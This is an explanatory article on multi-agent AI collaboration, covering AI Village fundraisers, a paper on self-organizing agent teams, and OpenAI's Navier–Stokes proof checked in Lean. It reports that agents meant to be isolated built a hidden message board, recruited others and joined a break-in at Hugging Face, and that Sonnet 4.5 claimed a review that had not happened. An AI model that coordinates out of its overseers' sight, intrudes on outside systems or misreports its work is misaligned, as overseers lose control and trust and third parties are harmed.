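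The records need checking. Claude models write AI Digest's summaries, which carry a warning that they may be inaccurate. Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its summary of the poverty project that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener". Tekofsky quotes it making almost the same claim during the project, and rejects the claim because Heifer's reply showed no sign of a review.

Some agreed goals in the Village did help other people. In 2025, four agents had to choose a charity and raise money for it. They looked at estimates of how much good each dollar would do and soon settled on Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements. They later added a malaria charity and raised $1,984 in all. This goal met all three standards because the agents agreed on it, the organisers had asked for it, and the money went to people in need.

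The agents who raised money for Doctors Without Borders in 2026 believed that the earlier total was only $232. When donations reached $235, gemini-3-1-pro announced a new record in *WE DID IT! $232 Benchmark Crushed*. An organiser corrected the figure, and the campaign finished at $510 from 17 donors, about a quarter of the 2025 total. The lower total doesn't show that the newer, more capable agents were worse at fundraising because, as Tekofsky (2026) points out in *More capable AI, less money raised*, people could no longer join the agents' chat and help them, and a fundraiser run by AI had lost its novelty.

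## Teams that learn how to work together

Agents sometimes work out for themselves how to organise a group. In the July 2026 episode at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work in isolation turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments and appointed recruiters, who looked for agents willing to gather information for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks. About 1,200 agents used the board, and hundreds later took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

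*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* begins with this episode as an example of how much a group's abilities depend on its organisation. Pappu and colleagues had previously found that teams with fixed discussion rules made poor use of an expert. In the new paper, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues had small teams improve their own organisation using problems with known answers, and they report that these teams solved problems none of their members could solve alone.

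### How a team revises its rules

The researchers formed two teams of three models. OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 worked on maths and physics, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 worked on general knowledge and logic. The models never changed, but each team learned a set of written discussion plans, called strategies. A strategy lists the phases, who speaks in each one, what the other agents see, and any special roles.

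Both teams started from an ordinary debate of two rounds that ended in a vote. They then revised this plan using 15 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school maths competition, or 25 graduate-level science questions:

1. The team discusses a training problem.
2. The member with the best score on the training problems reads the transcript and the result, and proposes up to three changed strategies.
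3. The team tries each one. If a strategy solves the problem, the team also tests it on five other training problems.
4. After six rounds of changes for each problem, software picks up to ten strategies that complement each other, and freezes them.

A separate copy of the reviewing model rejects any strategy that contains answers or facts from a training problem, so the team can't just memorise solutions.

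In one science discussion, Gemini identified a well-supported claim that the team had dropped on the way to its consensus. It proposed a "final auditor", an agent that brings such claims back and makes the others either accept or refute them. The software had hidden which model was which, and the agent Gemini chose as auditor was Gemini itself. With this strategy, the team solved the original problem and all five test problems. One of the maths strategies has an agent argue against any early consensus, and another gives DeepSeek's work less weight if it keeps differing from the others'.

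On a new problem, the team runs all ten strategies and gets ten candidate answers, each with a short written argument. One member then acts as judge, with instructions not to solve the problem itself and to reject a candidate only for a specific fault, such as an arithmetic error or a missing case. The number of candidates that share an answer matters only if the judge finds no fault in several of them. This takes a lot of computing, since the ten maths strategies require 68 discussion messages per problem, not counting the agents' separate solutions and the judge's work.

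### Three wrong answers and a repair

A problem from the February 2026 HMMT, a harder maths competition, starts with the whole numbers from 1 to 2,100. Pairs of numbers are repeatedly replaced by their greatest common divisor and least common multiple until nothing changes. The task is to find how many divisors the 2,026th smallest number then has. All three team members gave wrong answers at first.

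In the discussion, o3-mini supplied the method. Replacing 12 and 18 with 6 and 36 leaves the same powers of 2 in the pair, because one number still contains 2² and the other 2¹. The list of powers therefore never changes for any prime, and the 2,026th smallest number ends up with the 2,026th smallest power of each. Of the starting numbers, 1,969 contain at most 2³ and 2,035 contain at most 2⁴, so the power of 2 is 2⁴. Doing the same for the other primes gives:

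2⁴ × 3³ × 5² × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 × 19 × 23

To count the divisors, one adds 1 to each exponent and multiplies the results. o3-mini counted only five primes with an exponent of 1:

5 × 4 × 3 × 2⁵ = 1,920

DeepSeek objected that there are six such primes, from 7 to 23:

5 × 4 × 3 × 2⁶ = 3,840

Claude rechecked the powers of 2, 3 and 5, and o3-mini wrote up the correct answer, 3,840. A vote or a perfect selector would have failed because none of the first answers was 3,840. DeepSeek's criticism was also correct, unlike the criticisms that led to the right answers in the 2023 debates. Still, o3-mini had written out all six primes itself and might have found its mistake by rereading. The correction came from the member that two of the learned strategies treat as the least reliable, which shows the danger of learning to discount a teammate.

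In another discussion, only Claude had the right answer, 178, while the other two agents had 32. They had included sequences that start at 4 and go down, although the sequence had to reach 24. Claude showed that 24 would have to be term number −19, and both agents changed their answers. In the experiments by Hao's group, an agent that alone had the right answer usually gave in to its peers, but here Claude could point to a step that was plainly impossible.

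### Scores on eight benchmarks

To test whether one agent could do as well for the same cost, Pappu's group had a single model carry out the learned strategies, playing every role itself. The table gives average percentages over five maths and physics benchmarks and three knowledge and logic benchmarks:

| Method | Maths and physics | Knowledge and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Best member | 48.8 | 65.9 |
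| Ordinary debate | 52.7 | 70.2 |
| Vote among ten answers from one model | 55.4 | 67.5 |
| Three copies of one model, learned strategies | 56.0 | 70.9 |
| One agent playing every role, equal cost | 58.7 | 72.1 |
| Mixed team, learned strategies | 66.7 | 72.8 |
| Perfect selector | 59.0 | 79.6 |

In maths and physics, the mixed team beat the equal-cost agent by eight points on average. Its lead was 17.5 points on the 2025 AIME, 10.7 on the 2024 AIME, 8.8 in physics and 2.7 on the 2026 AIME. The two methods tied at 39.4% on the HMMT, the source of the divisor problem. The 2025 AIME lead amounts to about five problems out of 30, and the 2024 lead to fewer than two out of 15, because the team had used the other half of that year's problems for training. The equal-cost agent was also too weak a comparison in physics. It was o3-mini, which scored 68.4%, while Claude scored 71.1% without any strategies.

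The benefit of mixing models is clearer. Three copies of o3-mini using the same strategies scored almost 11 points below the mixed team, and they also scored below a single copy playing every role. On knowledge and logic, the mixed team's lead over the equal-cost agent is one or two questions out of 275.

### What the perfect selector had to choose from

The perfect selector scored 59.0% in maths and physics, and the team scored 66.7%. Pappu's group conclude that discussion created solutions the members didn't have. But the selector chose among one answer from each member, while the team held ten discussions. A model that fails once may succeed on another try. Suppose that each model solves a certain problem in 10% of its attempts, independently. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is:

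1 − 0.9³ = 0.27

With ten attempts by each model, it is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96

Real attempts by one model are less independent than this, but they do vary. On a chemistry question that the researchers give as an example, GPT-4.1 started with the right answer in an ordinary debate and with a wrong one in a discussion that used a learned strategy.

Their scores also show that a method can beat this selector without discussion. On the 2024 AIME, a vote among ten separate answers from o3-mini scored 75.8%, compared with 73.3% for the selector. The equal-cost agent, which worked alone, beat the selector on three of the five benchmarks. A better test would be to give the same judge 30 separate answers from the three models, but the paper doesn't include it.

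The benefit of learning is just as hard to isolate. The ordinary debate that the teams started from scored 54.1% in maths and physics, well below the learned strategies, and 69.6% on knowledge and logic. But the teams ran that debate once and took a vote, while they ran ten learned strategies and used a judge. Running the original debate ten times with the same judge might have closed part of the gap.

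The transcripts show that agents can fix each other's work and reach an answer none of them started with. It is unclear from the scores how often this happens, or how often more attempts would have produced the same answer.

All six models were also well behind the best available in September 2026. The researchers chose them because stronger models already solve nearly everything on several of the benchmarks. A user facing problems of this difficulty could therefore use a stronger model instead of a team. The results don't show whether stronger models would gain as much on problems they find hard.

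### Producing an answer and recognising it

On knowledge and logic, at least one of the team's ten candidate answers was right on 87.9% of questions, but the final answer was right on only 72.8%. The judge therefore picked a right candidate about 83% of the time when there was one. In maths and physics, at least one candidate was right on 75.2% of questions and the final answer was right on 66.7%. The loss was largest on the HMMT, where the figures were 54.5% and 39.4%.

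The 87.9% overstates how often the team had worked out the answer, because many of the questions were multiple-choice. Ten random guesses among four options include the right one 94% of the time:

1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 0.94

The team's rate was also 94.0% on the graduate-level science questions, which have four options. A correct letter somewhere among ten candidates is weak evidence of correct reasoning, even though the candidates weren't random guesses. Part of the gap may therefore come from lucky answers with poor arguments, which a careful judge would have good reason to reject.

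### Measuring demonstrability

Pappu's group expected teams to gain most on tasks with high demonstrability, where agents can tell right reasoning from wrong. To measure it, they paired a right candidate with a wrong one for the same problem and asked ten other models which was better. They showed each pair in both orders, so that a preference for the first position would cancel out. These are the results:

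| Benchmark | Judges chose the right argument | Team's gain over its best member |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 68.7% | 29.0 points |
| AIME 2025 | 55.9% | 20.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 20.3 |
| Logic puzzles | 53.7% | 10.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 53.4% | 7.3 |
| HMMT 2026 | 51.9% | 13.1 |
| Difficult exam questions | 51.7% | 2.7 |
| Physics | 42.3% | 6.1 |

The researchers compared the order of the benchmarks in the two columns with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are opposite. For each benchmark, one takes the difference between its two ranks and squares it. The HMMT ranks sixth for demonstrability and fourth for gain, so it contributes 4. The squares add up to 8, and with eight benchmarks the correlation is:

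1 − (6 × 8) ÷ (8 × (8² − 1)) = 0.90

The association stays strong, between 0.86 and 0.96, if any one benchmark is left out, but the panel's percentages are a reason for caution. Random guessing would pick the right argument half the time, and on six of the eight benchmarks the panel did only two to six points better. In physics it preferred the wrong argument. The panel consisted of small or old models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma 3 4B, so its scores may reflect what weak models can recognise rather than how easy the reasoning is to check. Several ranks also depend on tiny differences, such as 51.9% against 51.7%.

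There are only eight benchmarks, and three of them are editions of the same competition, which take the top three places in both columns. A simpler explanation, that the team gained more where it had more room to improve, fits nearly as well. Ranking the benchmarks by how many questions the best member got wrong gives a correlation of 0.76 with the gains. To show that demonstrability causes the gains, an experimenter would have to make the arguments for the same problems easier to check and see whether the team improved. The researchers leave that experiment to future work.

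### Ten thousand agents and a problem about fluids

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem used far more agents and had a much more reliable way to recognise a correct answer. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force.

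OpenAI divided its agents into groups and let them exchange messages only within their group. The agents could run code and read a saved copy of the internet. Some groups had to prove that flows stay smooth, and others had to find a flow that breaks down. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on in new prompts. The group that found the proof had received one of these prompts.

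That group also had a head start. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens during the Navier–Stokes work, or roughly 48,000 for each of their 2.7 million messages. Few messages can have been that long, so the agents probably wrote most of their text while working on their own. OpenAI doesn't describe how agents in a group settled disagreements. It also didn't compare them with agents that couldn't communicate, and it switched to a better version of the model during the work, so the success doesn't show how much the messages contributed.

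According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's work relied heavily on a method by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had built singularities by combining infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow, but the force this required wasn't smooth. The remaining step was to find a version with a smooth force.

### Proof checking in place of agreement

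Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and running it through Lean's kernel, the program that verifies proofs, so that the check didn't rely on the agents' agreement. The kernel is a nearly perfect selector for problems that people can state in Lean, but it can't choose between two evacuation routes or two computer games. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check, so mathematicians don't have to take OpenAI's word for the result.

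Without such a check, research proofs are hard to judge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that experts would have to review the company's attempts at ten research problems before anyone could be confident in them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers and withdrew three a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had ruined an argument in one paper and the other two used a construction from that paper. About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, but none of these three did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on related fluid problems with AI, was more careful. He published three results that Lean had verified and held back another because its check hadn't finished, according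 to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

People still have to check that the Lean statement is the one they meant to prove. Lean would accept a short proof that a given flow either stays smooth or doesn't, and nobody would learn which. An early public attempt to state the Navier–Stokes problem in Lean had a similar form, asking for a proof that, for a given problem, a smooth solution exists or that it breaks down. In the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean's users, Kim Morrison pointed out problems with it. When somebody later claimed to be using this version, Tomas Skrivan wrote in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2026), "Honestly, I think it is wrong." OpenAI wrote its own statement and published it with the proof, so mathematicians can compare it with the official problem. Xena recommends further tests for any Lean code written by AI,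 and noted in November that nobody had yet run them systematically on the October papers.

The kernel can also have faults. de Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding them, and Lean's developers published reports on such faults twice in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check a proof several times. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of them and a proof that its checking method is sound. The developers then used AI to translate this kernel into Rust, a different programming language. Any remaining fault is probably in the software that turns the code into a running program, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that both languages' software has the same fault. Both kernels accepting a proof is therefore much better evidence than a unanimous vote among models that learned from the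 same text.
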